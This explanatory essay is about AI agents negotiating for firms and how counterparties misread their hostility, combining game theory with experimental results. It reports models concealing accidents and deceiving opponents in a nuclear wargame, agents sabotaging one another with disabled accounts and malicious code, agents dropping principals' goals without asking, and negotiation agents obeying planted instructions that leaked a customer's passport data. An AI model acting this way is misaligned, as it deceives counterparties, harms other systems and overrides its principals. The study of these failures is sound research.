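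They study it in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. For two firms, that might mean dealing fairly or squeezing the other. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points (R, for reward). If both defect, each gets 1 (P, for punishment). If only one defects, the defector gets 5 (T, for temptation) and the other gets 0 (S, for sucker). Tit-for-tat begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, in games without errors.

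Two tit-for-tat players who never slip earn 3 points a round for ever. Suppose one of them defects by mistake. The other copies the defection in the next round, by which time the first has gone back to cooperating, and from then on they take turns, one earning 5 while the other earns 0. They average 2.5 until there is another mistake, which is equally likely to restore cooperation or to tip both into constant defection. A further mistake moves them from constant defection back to taking turns. Over a long enough game they spend a quarter of their time cooperating, half taking turns and a quarter defecting:

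¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25

This is also what two players would earn by tossing coins. Making errors rarer delays the decline but doesn't change where it ends, as long as some errors still occur. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise. Real relationships are shorter than the mathematics assumes. If each firm makes an error on 1% of its moves, the first error comes after about 50 rounds on average. Two people who meet each quarter would take about 12 years to reach that point, while two agents could reach it in an afternoon.

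### How much to forgive

Molander's remedy is to forgive some defections unconditionally. *Generous tit-for-tat* always answers cooperation with cooperation, but answers a defection with cooperation some of the time, with probability q. The published optimum, which the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund took up in 1992, is the smaller of two limits:

q = min [ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P) ]

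The limit on the left comes from a partner who squeezes once and then goes back to fair dealing. The squeeze gains T − R, or 2 points. In the next round the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − q, and if it does, the partner loses R − S, or 3 points. The squeeze gains nothing overall as long as 3(1 − q) is at least 2, so q can be at most one third. The limit on the right comes from a partner who squeezes every time, earning 5 points when forgiven and 1 point otherwise. This averages less than the 3 points from fair dealing as long as q is below one half, the bound that *Evolutionary games on graphs* gives for resisting constant defectors. The smaller limit is one third, so for these payoffs the generous player forgives one defection in three.

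Two players who both follow it recover quickly. The mistake and each retaliation after it have a one-in-three chance of going unanswered, so a mistake leads to two retaliations on average. When mistakes are rare, the players earn close to 3 points a round.

Forgiving at this rate, exactly one third, removes the reward for exploitation but doesn't protect the player being exploited. Against a partner who squeezes on every order, strict tit-for-tat earns 1 point a round and the generous rule earns two thirds of a point. A partner who squeezes on every other order averages 3 points, the same as for dealing fairly, while the generous player's average falls to about 2.2. A cautious firm would therefore forgive slightly less often than the formula allows.

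How well generosity does also depends on who else is in the market. *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grim, 1996) repeated a simulation by Nowak and Sigmund in which 121 rules competed over 12,000 generations and the successful ones spread. Constant defectors led at first. A slightly error-prone tit-for-tat then eliminated them, and only then did more forgiving rules take over, forgiving first 10% of defections, then 20%, then 30%. While the defectors were thriving, the rule that forgave 30% shrank to less than a trillionth of its original share, and in any real population it would have died out. When Grim instead placed the players on a grid, where each dealt with its neighbours and copied the most successful one, the best rule forgave two defections in three. That rule would do very badly in a mixed market, because a constant squeezer would earn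 3.7 points from it.

People seem to respond to generosity much as the models predict. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, found that unintended errors reduced cooperation when a partner followed strict tit-for-tat, and that generosity helped. Klapwijk and Van Lange, in *Promoting Cooperation and Trust in "Noisy" Situations*, argue that generosity works by communicating trust. That is a reason to expect it to work less well coming from an AI agent. If the carton maker's agent lets an insult pass, the food company may think the model lets everything pass, and so learn nothing about whether the owner trusts the company.

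Bargainers also usually take turns, whereas players in the standard game move at the same time. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* shows that when players alternate and remember only the latest moves, rules that sustain cooperation exist only if errors are rare enough. If the giver loses half as much as the receiver gains from a cooperative act, errors must affect fewer than 25% of moves. If the giver loses 80% as much, the limit falls to 10%. Agents negotiating over thin margins therefore have less room for error. Longer memory may help, and agents have plenty of it. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* reports that as players remember more rounds, rules that sustain cooperation become more common relative to rules that sustain mutual defection.

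### Mistakes that the erring side doesn't know about

*Contrition* places the loss from a mistaken defection on the side that erred, whereas forgiveness leaves it with the injured side. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) gives each player a good or bad standing. Defecting without provocation puts a player in bad standing, but retaliating against such a defection does not. The contrite version of tit-for-tat defects only when it is in good standing and the other player is not. If a contrite player defects by mistake, it accepts one retaliation without hitting back, and both then return to cooperation, each having lost a single point. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) found that generosity works well against players who haven't adapted to noise, and that contrition does better once they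 have.

Contrition repairs an *implementation error*, an act that differs from what the actor's principal intended. It fails after a *perception error*, in which one side acts as intended and the other misreads the act. Suppose the food company pays on time but the carton maker's software records the payment as late. The carton maker retaliates, and the food company sees an unprovoked attack and retaliates in turn. Neither gives way, because each is sure that the other started it. Boerlijst and colleagues show that the two contrite players then alternate between payoffs of 5 and 0, just as strict tit-for-tat players do. They compare contrition with Pavlov, a rule that cooperates only if both players made the same move in the previous round. Pavlov recovers from both kinds of error, but an opponent that always squeezes can exploit it badly.

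| Rule, when both players use it | After an unintended act | After a misread act | Points per round against a constant squeezer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict tit-for-tat | Feud, averaging 2.5 | Feud, averaging 2.5 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (forgives one in three) | Recovers | Recovers | 0.67 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | Recovers after one retaliation | Feud, averaging 2.5 | 1 |
| Pavlov | Recovers after one round of mutual defection | Recovers | 0.5 |

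In these games a player always knows when it has made an error, because the same player chooses the move and makes it. When an agent makes the move, its principal may not know. The five o'clock deadline was an implementation error, but the purchasing manager doesn't know about it and so sees no reason to be contrite. When the carton maker shortens its credit terms, the manager takes this for a fresh attack and retaliates. An off-mandate act that nobody reports to the principal therefore has the same effect as a perception error, even if both principals are contrite and would accept a fair rebuke.

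The agent could be contrite on the manager's behalf, but only if it can tell that it made a mistake. It can check a price against the 45-cent limit, but the manager gave it no instruction about tone. If it doesn't see its deadline as a mistake, it won't see the owner's response as fair. Reports to the principal won't reliably solve the problem either, because Pan and colleagues found that agents sometimes mislead their own users. Unless somebody reads the messages, forgiveness by the injured side is a more dependable remedy than contrition.

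### What speed and scale change

In the reaction model, speed changes how soon hostility settles but not the level it settles at. With k at 0.9, the two sides cover 90% of the distance to that level in 22 rounds. At one exchange a week, that takes about five months, which gives someone time to question what is happening. At one exchange a minute, it takes 22 minutes. If k is above 1, hostility keeps growing, so speed also determines how high it gets before a person checks. With k at 1.1 and b at 1, it reaches about 18 after ten rounds and 63 after twenty. Speed also helps repair, since two generous agents could start and end a feud before either principal heard of it.

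Cyber conflict already has this mixture of fast exchanges and slow decisions. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) discusses 48 propositions about cyber conflict that Jervis, Jason Healey and Divyam Nandrajog had collected. According to these propositions, cyber conflict moves at network speed tactically but more slowly at operational and strategic levels, and signalling intent is problematic. A firm's agents may likewise trade offers in seconds while people take weeks to decide on a change of supplier. The slower human decisions act as a brake, which a firm gives up if it lets an agent end contracts as well as haggle over them.

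A large buyer's agent may negotiate with a thousand suppliers at once, so even rare mistakes become routine. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, agents with a user invented pressure at a rate of 0.9%. At that rate, a thousand negotiations would produce about nine baseless threats. Each supplier who receives one doesn't know about the others and may take it personally. Only the buyer can see how all its suppliers are reacting. If forty of them become unfriendly in the same week, the most likely explanation is something they have in common, such as the buyer's new software. A purchasing department that looks at its suppliers one at a time will miss this or suspect them of acting together.

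Using the same model on both sides could raise the risk further, because both agents may then misread in the same direction. In the reaction model with k at 0.9, a misreading on both sides produces about twice the hostility of a misreading on one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists correlated failures among similar systems, along with feedback loops, as ways networks of agents can go wrong, and warns that errors which are acceptable in isolation could compound. But two copies of one model could conceivably read each other's stock phrases better than two different models would.

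The worry about sameness has some theoretical support. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 selfish players who kept adjusting how often they cooperated after the other side's cooperation and after its defection. When all of them learned at the same rate, they ended in constant defection. When their learning rates varied, they reached generous tit-for-tat. Cooperating more benefits a player only if others reciprocate strongly enough, and slow learners kept reciprocation above that threshold because they were still rewarding cooperation when the rest had stopped forgiving. But the simulated players weren't language models, and most deployed agents don't retrain themselves between messages, so this result shows only that uniformity can matter a great deal in some populations.

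A less obvious drawback of consistency is that it removes accidental generosity. People sometimes let a hard term pass because they are busy, forget a slight or can't face another argument, but an agent set to match every hard term never does. However, an operator can program an agent to forgive at a chosen rate, and at random so that nobody can predict which hard term will go unanswered. Few human negotiators could do that reliably. Jervis notes that merely contesting an issue raises the stakes, since retreat is more painful after a state has committed its reputation. Software has no prestige to lose, so an agent can withdraw a demand without embarrassment if its mandate allows, though researchers have only begun to test in simulated crises whether language models actually back down. Hammond and colleagues name rigid and mistaken commitments as a further danger, and a rule such as "drop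 any supplier that refuses twice" would be one example.

Agents also lack the informal channel that lets people stop a quarrel early. Either principal could still call the other, but their agents can exchange any number of messages without either principal learning of the quarrel.

### From harder terms to lost supply

In procurement, each step of an escalation would be easy to defend. The carton maker first cuts credit from 60 days to 30 and stops accepting rush orders at the normal price. The food company's software may record the shorter credit as a sign that the supplier is in financial trouble. Its agent therefore asks for a deposit against late delivery and moves a third of the order to another firm as a precaution. The carton maker's owner takes this as proof that the food company had a replacement lined up all along.

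Next, both sides hold back information. The carton maker used to mention when its paper mill was closing for maintenance, and the food company used to share its summer sales forecast. Neither has to do so, and each now thinks the other might use the information against it. This does more damage than the lost money, because it removes the evidence that could have corrected the misreading. In the reaction model, harder terms raise h and silence raises b. When the mill closes in June and the boxes arrive four days late, the food company has only its suspicion to explain the delay.

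The last step is to end the supply, and the prospect of it does harm in advance. The one-in-three rule for forgiveness assumes that there will always be another order. If each order has only a probability w of being followed by another, the retaliation that deters a squeeze may never come, and the limit falls to

q = 1 − (T − R) / [w(R − S)]

With a 90% chance of another order, the carton maker can safely forgive about one squeeze in four, and with an 80% chance, about one in six. At two thirds or below, it can't safely forgive any. An agent that threatens to take its business elsewhere in every message, as a matter of style, may therefore do harm even if the supplier isn't offended. If the supplier believes the threat, it has less reason to overlook the next mistake. If it has learned to ignore such threats, it will also ignore the one that the purchasing manager means.

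## Experiments in which agents misread each other

How far a quarrel escalates depends on how often each side misreads the other. Models of escalation use an assumed rate, but experiments with AI agents on both sides could measure it. The best-known experiments simulate crises between states. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues began this line of work in 2024 with a wargame among language models. According to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. A later tournament is closer to the carton maker's problem because some of the hostile acts in it were accidents, and only one side knew they were.

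### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played once against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. Nine games could run to 40 turns, and the other twelve had a deadline between turns 12 and 20.

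Every turn, each model assessed its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose both a public signal of what it was going to do and an actual move, which could differ from the signal. The two sides moved at the same time and saw each other's signal and move afterwards. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the other side's capital, and saw only verbal descriptions of them. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000. A formal protest scored 3, a full-scale conventional assault 80, an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration 125, and a tactical nuclear strike 450. The side with the more escalatory move gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game.

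Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a model chose a move at 125 or above, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a move one to three steps more escalatory. The affected model learned that the change was unintended, but its opponent saw only the resulting move. This is an implementation error, like the food company's five o'clock deadline, except that the leader knows about it and can explain it.

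Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns. The game prompted the models to consider telling the other side that a move had been unintended, but none ever did. Some looked for an advantage in the accidents instead. GPT-5.2 wrote that an accident had opened a "'madman' window", since its opponent might now expect it to escalate unpredictably. Claude wrote that its own accident, "which they don't know was accidental", could provide cover for deliberate nuclear posturing.

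Payne suggests that the models kept quiet either because ambiguity served their interests or because they had few ways to communicate. These passages favour the first explanation, because the models understood what the opponent didn't know. Silence was also a reasonable choice in this game. Escalating gained territory, and a model that had attacked on purpose could have sent the same apology, so an opponent had little reason to believe one. A firm that wants to keep a supplier has different incentives, and its agent might well admit an accident. In two games GPT-5.2 had no chance to explain, because the accident turned its move into all-out nuclear war and ended the game.

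The opponents took accidents for deliberate acts. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote of a "consistent escalation bias" and "low reliability of immediate signaling". After another, Gemini wrote that Claude had gone beyond its stated intent "in four of the last five turns" and was willing to shatter international norms. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the same tendency that Jones and Harris found in readers of assigned essays.

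### Whether the models were wrong to see intent

Payne supports this diagnosis by quoting the models' reasoning, which shows that they sometimes took an accident as a sign of character. The quotations don't show how often this happened or whether the models described deliberate escalation differently. The game did not require models to estimate how likely it was that a move had been unintended, so the tournament provides no error rate for their judgments of intent.

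The other figures allow a rough check:

| Model | Move matched its signal | Move went further | Move fell short | Average forecast error (points) | Forecast bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 85 | −6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 149 | −55 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 97 | +43 |

The bias is the opponent's actual move minus the forecast. By this measure, GPT-5.2 expected its opponents to be milder than they were, Gemini expected them to be more aggressive, and Claude was about right on average.

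Multiplying each model's rate of going further than its signal by its number of turns gives about 105 such moves in the tournament. Even if all 46 accidents were among them, more than half were deliberate. Intent was therefore a defensible guess, but a model that always assumed it could have been wrong in up to 44% of cases, which is too often to justify near-certainty. The share of accidents would have been somewhat higher at nuclear levels, the only levels where they could happen.

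Gemini's complaint about four turns in five was probably a fair description of Claude. Even at the highest accident rate of 15%, the chance of four or more accidents in five turns is about 0.2%. Gemini may still have misread the latest move.

Whether the models were biased also depends on what they knew. Payne doesn't say whether the game told them that their opponents could have accidents. If it didn't, a model had no particular reason to doubt that a move was intended, so assuming it was intended was hardly a bias. But a model that had already had an accident itself could have worked out that its opponent might have one too. Failing to do so would be a more serious mistake, and the one most worth testing for.

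The game itself may have led models to mistake accidents for deception. It kept a record of nuclear moves that went far beyond what an opponent had signaled, under a heading that called them "significant past deceptions", and an entry could influence a model's assessments for ten turns or more. Payne does not say that accidents were excluded from this record, so a model that called an accident deceitful may have been repeating its prompt. The briefings also encouraged this interpretation by describing one of the two leaders as erratic, with a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk.

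In one passage, GPT-5.2 made the opposite mistake. It noticed that Claude kept going further than it had signaled, and concluded that Claude either misjudged how its moves would look or "cannot reliably control their own escalation pathway", which is close to calling the escalation an accident. Payne treats this as an error too, believing that Claude escalated on purpose, and says GPT-5.2 was projecting its own restraint onto an opponent that had none. The quotations therefore include both kinds of misattribution, and it would take a count to show which was more common.

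### Accidents recorded as choices

A critique posted on LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects to the tournament's accidents, which could make a move more aggressive but never less. Accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, and Payne's totals count the resulting moves as the models' own. Payne states that GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but also writes that it "proved willing" to go that far.

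An accident can make an honest signal look deceptive. In a game about the survival of a regime, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear threat on turn 18 but launched a conventional assault. On turn 19 it signalled 725, meaning several tactical nuclear strikes, and chose the same level, but an accident raised the action to 1,000. Payne lists the signal as 725 and the action as 1,000, and presents the attack as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for not following through.

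If the other figures also record outcomes and not choices, they understate how honest the models were. Claude's record would be the most affected. Its moves went beyond its signals in only 3% of cases below 200 points, but in 70% between 200 and 500 and in 60% above that. Payne reads this as a strategy of building trust when little was at stake and breaking it later. But an accident both lifts a move into a higher band and separates it from its signal, so accidents would inflate the two higher percentages. The passage Payne quotes as Claude's admission is also about going beyond the move Claude expected from its opponent, not beyond its own signal.

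The scale also makes the contrast look sharper. Payne counted a move as matching if it was within 50 points of the signal. By this measure, a model that announced artillery exchanges at the border (60) and launched an all-out conventional war (100) matched its signal, but one that announced a forward deployment of nuclear weapons (175) and carried out a nuclear test (250) did not.

Some deception was certainly deliberate. In one game, Claude signalled 175 but acted at 850, six steps higher, and an accident could account for at most three steps. Innocent misreadings are hard to study in this tournament because opponents that lie on purpose give each other good reason to be suspicious, whereas a supplier may have no such reason to suspect a customer's agent.

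In the tournament's clearest misreading, which involved no accident, Claude correctly learned GPT-5.2's habit of holding back but didn't see that a deadline would change it. GPT-5.2 lost all four games against the other models without a deadline, but won six out of eight with one. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory and wrote that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking". Claude forecast a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy major cities and won. A supplier could make the same mistake with a customer whose agent is usually mild but has different instructions for the last week of the quarter.

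### Replies to the tournament

Newer models have replaced the three Payne tested, and 21 games are too few to learn much about rare events even for those models. Nobody appears to have rerun the tournament with the accidents changed or removed. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes something closer to a small replication of the tournament's main finding, that AI players readily escalate. Payne had found tactical nuclear use in 95% of games.

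League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, simulated a crisis between two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. The AI players set their own goals and described their moves freely, whereas Payne's chose from a menu. In the first version, the players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided both war and demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only in a third version, in which League and Dawson told the side with the new weapons to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They say they can't tell whether the models, the goals or the menu explain the difference from Payne's results, and propose a few hundred runs with a single model to find out.

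They were answering an essay by Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame the aggression on training texts that are full of deterrence theory and short on examples of de-escalation. If that is right, the aggression is default behaviour, and an observer can infer little from it about whoever deployed the agent. Aggression that comes from the stated goal, however, is evidence of what somebody asked for. In the third version, an observer who saw the missiles and inferred an uncompromising instruction would have been right.

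### Losing track of what the other side agreed to

Two agents can also misunderstand each other when neither is trying to deceive. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, gave pairs of agents a shared, limited supply of materials such as wood and stone. Each agent had private projects that needed particular mixtures of these materials. The agents could send up to five messages each and then placed their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceeded the supply of any material, both earned nothing that round.

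Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 four-round games in every combination. Yao and colleagues used only problems that each model could solve alone when it had all the information, so they attribute the failures to the interaction and not to poor reasoning.

Pairs of agents earned much more when they could talk. In the games where their goals conflicted most, pairs that could talk earned 63.2% of the best possible joint reward, and pairs that couldn't earned 18.0%. When the goals were fully compatible, talk raised the figure from 56.8% to 87.2%. But even with talk, orders exceeded the supply in 15.7% of all rounds, and in 24.7% of rounds in the games where goals conflicted most.

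Yao and colleagues identify four causes of failure. Agents lacked a shared history, stuck to an early proposal, split things equally when another division would have earned more in total, or lost track of what they had agreed. The last of these could easily look like bad faith. An agent that agrees to leave the stone to its partner and then orders it anyway may have confused two proposals, but its partner sees a broken promise. If the carton maker's agent agrees to Wednesday and then books Friday, the purchasing manager will see the same thing. Yao and colleagues measured how well the pairs coordinated, not what each agent believed about the other's motives. They also recorded the agents' private notes and messages, so somebody could search those for accusations.

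The evidence that agents learn from failure is weaker than Yao and colleagues suggest. They point out that after a round in which orders exceeded the supply, the next round produced a positive score 83.3% of the time. But 84.3% of all rounds stayed within the supply, whether or not they followed a failure. Because failures are more common in the harder games, a near-average result after a failure may reflect some learning, though probably not much. In 81.7% of games, the pair found the best joint plan in at least one round.

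Remembering earlier rounds helped some agents coordinate but also led some to repeat mediocre plans. In some games, Yao and colleagues erased one agent's memory after every round. This lowered the share of rounds with the best joint plan by 7.7 percentage points for Qwen and 6.3 for GPT-5 mini, but did not lower it for Claude. Qwen did better with the erasures, though, when goals were fully compatible. After settling on a mediocre plan, pairs with intact memories repeated it in 31 of 51 cases, compared with 5 of 24 when one agent's memory had been erased. Years of correspondence with a customer might likewise help an agent understand them or lead it to repeat last year's terms.

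Pairs of different models often did better than pairs of the same model, which is evidence against the idea that two copies of a model will understand each other best. When goals conflicted most, Claude and GPT-5 mini together earned 79.8% of the best joint reward, while two copies of GPT-5 mini earned 68.2% and two copies of Claude earned 63.7%. But when the conflict was milder, GPT-5 mini did worse with Qwen than with another copy of itself.

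### Mistaking conflicting instructions for sabotage

An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) is closer to the carton maker's situation, because each agent was carrying out somebody else's instructions. Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model access to the same software, written in Python, and told each copy to convert it to a different language. At first, none of the copies knew that the others existed. Anthropic let them work for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each of several models.

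Each copy soon found that something was undoing its work. The conflict came from the instructions, but according to Anthropic, all the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that kept shutting down the others' programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. Once the sabotage started, the assumption of hostility became correct, as in the spirals that Jervis described.

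Some agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions. They apologised in notes left among the files, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. The newer models did this far more often. Claude Mythos 5 ended 98% of its runs in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. This is a good reason not to assume that Payne's results describe current models. But even the stronger Mythos-class agents often locked the others out before making peace.

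This is probably the closest existing evidence of agents blaming each other for what their instructions caused, but it doesn't include a rate of misattribution. Anthropic reports how the conflicts ended, but not how many agents initially suspected sabotage, how strongly they suspected it or what changed their minds. All three agents in a run were also copies of one model, so the experiment can't show whether different models would be more or less suspicious of each other.

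Some agents made truces by giving up what their principals wanted. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up the conversions they had been told to make. They did not ask their principals, who might have been glad of the peace or furious about the result. An agent that ends a quarrel by dropping its principal's demand also misleads the other side, which may conclude that the principal never cared much about it. If the carton maker's agent settled an argument by accepting 41 cents, the food company would learn nothing about what the owner thought of the price.

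Anthropic also tested whether an agent could spot an unreliable source. A listener had to make decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the listener. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of the Sonnet models' decisions fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. The listener could catch the liar because the scouts' reports overlapped, so a false report eventually contradicted an honest one. The carton maker's owner hears about the food company's wishes from only one agent and has no other report to compare.

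### The experiment still to be run

None of the crisis games can show whether a counterparty misjudges a principal, because the models play the leaders themselves rather than representing someone else. The closest case is the accident rule in Payne's game, where the model is in the position of a principal and the rule behaves like an agent that carries out 85% to 95% of nuclear-level orders faithfully. But the rule never writes a message, and the leader always knows when the rule has departed from an order.

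A direct test would start with principals whose aims are on record. Experimenters could recruit people as buyers, paying half of them for keeping a supplier and half for replacing it. Each buyer would instruct an agent. To control how closely the agents follow these instructions, the experimenters would have them write from the instructions in a known share of cases, such as 0%, 30%, 70% or 100%, and from a neutral prompt in the rest. They would also run each model without a principal beforehand to learn how often it sends ultimatums by default.

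Readers on the supplier's side would estimate the chance that the buyer was hostile before and after seeing any messages, and would earn more for more accurate estimates. They would then choose a reply that cost them real money if they had misjudged the buyer, and say how much they blamed the buyer, the agent and the provider. Some readers should be people and others AI agents, since agents will do much of the reading. The experiment must include hostile buyers, because if every buyer meant well, a reader who excused everything would get a perfect score.

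The results would show how faithful readers assume an agent to be, whether or not they have ever thought about it. If a message multiplies a reader's odds of hostility by L, rearranging the earlier formula gives the fidelity that the reader is assuming:

f = d(L − 1) / [(a − d) − L(c − d)]

Here a, c and d are the chances that a hostile principal, a cooperative one and the model by default would send the message (80%, 10% and 50% in the earlier illustration). If an ultimatum raised a reader's estimate of the chance of hostility from 20% to 50%, the odds rose by a factor of 4, which implies that the reader assumed a fidelity of 79%. If the true figure was 30%, that reader blamed the buyer for much of what the model did. Asking readers for an estimate before they see the message also separates this error from general suspicion, which would raise that first estimate.

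In the 0% condition, the messages contain no information about the buyer, so any change in a reader's estimate is a mistake and can be identified without a formula. Another group could read the same messages believing that a human assistant had written them. Comparing the groups would show whether people make more allowance for software than for human assistants.

None of this would be especially difficult. If readers' estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, about 100 readers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference. An even easier first step would be to rerun Payne's tournament with a few changes. Researchers would tell half of the models that opponents can have accidents, stop labelling large gaps as deceptions, let accidents soften moves as well as harden them, and ask each model after every surprising move how likely the opponent was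 to have meant it.

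## What principals can disclose, and what disclosure costs them

The food company could spare the carton maker's owner much of this guesswork by disclosing more about itself and its agent. It could disclose five things, each of which would prevent a different mistake.

| What the food company discloses | Mistake it could prevent | What it could cost the company |
|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote the message | Hearing a person's temper in a stock phrase | Some suppliers may resent dealing with a machine, or try to trick it |
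| The agent works for the food company | Treating an old customer as a stranger | Suppliers may charge a large buyer more |
| What the agent may commit to | Taking a proposal for a promise, or an improvised deadline for company policy | The supplier may learn how far the agent can go |
| Which model the agent runs on, and with what settings | Mistaking the model's habits for the company's attitude | The supplier can exploit the model's weaknesses |
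| What the company wants | Mistaking hurry for hostility | The supplier can charge for the hurry |

An owner who learns that an AI wrote the ultimatum has a reason to take it less seriously, but doesn't know how much less. To judge that, the owner needs to know something about how the model usually writes, so the model's name is worth disclosing as well.

The buyer's name matters mostly because it identifies the buyer's past dealings with the owner. An owner who didn't know the ultimatum came from a customer of six years would have less reason to doubt that it was hostile.

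But a name can leave out others who influence the agent. Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that the company that trains a model, the one that hosts it, the developer who builds the agent and the user who instructs it all shape what it does, so it is unclear which of them counts as the principal. They cite a test of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. If the food company's procurement software favoured suppliers that paid the software's vendor, the carton maker might get a cold message that served the vendor rather than the food company.

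Principals can disclose what their agents may commit to without revealing a price limit. One line saying that Matt Robb still had to confirm any visit would have saved a trip for the buyer who waited 20 minutes for his keyboard. The food company could say that its agent may agree prices and delivery dates for single orders but cannot drop a supplier. The owner would then know that "the order goes to someone else" was at most a threat about one order.

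Naming the model reveals the agent's bargaining habits and helps a dishonest counterparty choose which tricks to try. In one of Liu's simulated negotiations, the other side's message contained a fake compliance check demanding a customer's passport number and home address, and the customer's agent supplied both. The 17 models obeyed planted instructions in 5% to 57% of the negotiations that contained them, depending on the model.

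### What a disclosed limit costs

If the carton maker learns that the food company will pay up to 45 cents, it can hold out for 45. Liu estimated the loss from this kind of disclosure with SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a test with 1,764 scenarios in which an agent negotiates for a person over matters such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. A fixed script sets how much the other side concedes, so Liu could run the same negotiation with and without a sentence that reveals the principal's limit. A deal at the limit scores 0, and the best deal a faithful agent could get scores 1.

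A careful agent that followed hand-written rules averaged 0.70. When Liu added one sentence stating its limit and changed nothing else, its average fell to 0.00 and it closed deals in 60% of scenarios, down from 82%.

The zero follows from the script, which tells the counterparty to offer exactly the disclosed limit and hold there. It measures the loss from candour against an opponent that always takes full advantage. Liu also tried the added sentence with two small language models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5 4B. In scenarios where the model reached a deal both with and without the sentence and hadn't already given away its limit, the sentence lowered the score by about 0.3 for each model. Across all scenarios where a deal was possible, it also reduced the share that ended in a deal by 18 percentage points for Gemma and 11 for Qwen.

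Liu acknowledges that today's language models bargain more gently than the script and often fail to exploit a limit they know. In the simulated car sales, knowing the other side's priorities didn't reliably help an agent either. A food company whose supplier uses such a model might therefore lose little by disclosing its limit now, but the supplier will still know that limit when it upgrades to a model that might exploit it.

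Agents often reveal their principals' limits when the principals haven't chosen to disclose them. In one of Liu's scenarios, an internet company offered a customer a $140 credit. The customer's agent asked for $165 but added that the customer would file a complaint unless the credit was at least $145, and she got $145. Sixteen of the 17 models revealed the limit more often than they agreed to terms worse than it, so keeping a limit secret is evidently a different skill from keeping to it.

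Under the script, an agent that admits to a deadline, a lack of alternatives or eagerness for a deal also gets at most half the concessions the counterparty could otherwise make. The food company faces this problem with its packing line. Telling the owner that the line stops on Thursday would persuade the owner that the company is in a hurry rather than hostile, but would also give the owner a reason to hold out for 50 cents.

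### Agents trained to give nothing away

Developers can train agents to keep such facts to themselves. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, first separate the information an agent must share to do its job, such as the quantity and delivery date, from private facts that the other side could use against the principal. They count leakage as harmful to the extent that an opponent can recover those private facts from the agent's reply:

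L = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

For each private fact i, wᵢ is its severity, from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and sᵢ is how far the opponent can reconstruct it, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully), with intermediate values of 0.33 and 0.67. Suppose the food company has three private facts: the stoppage on Thursday (severity 3), the 45-cent limit (3) and having no other approved supplier (2). Its agent writes that Wednesday is "absolutely essential". If an opponent can mostly work out the stoppage (0.67), partly work out the lack of alternatives (0.33) and learn nothing about the limit, L is (3 × 0.67 + 2 × 0.33) / 8, or about 33%. L counts the stoppage and the lack of alternatives even though the agent stated neither.

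In training, another language model plays the opponent. It sees the conversation but not the private facts, and writes down what it can infer. The agent's reward is its usefulness to the principal minus half the leakage. Training cut leakage from 58% to 19% for the small model Qwen3 4B and from 37% to 6% for Llama 3.1 8B, and both also became somewhat more useful. Claude Opus 4.8, without this training, leaked 11%. When Huang and colleagues left the opponent's inferences out of training and only checked replies against the list of private facts, the trained model leaked about 23 percentage points more. Much of the benefit therefore came from teaching the agent to withhold clues to the private facts.

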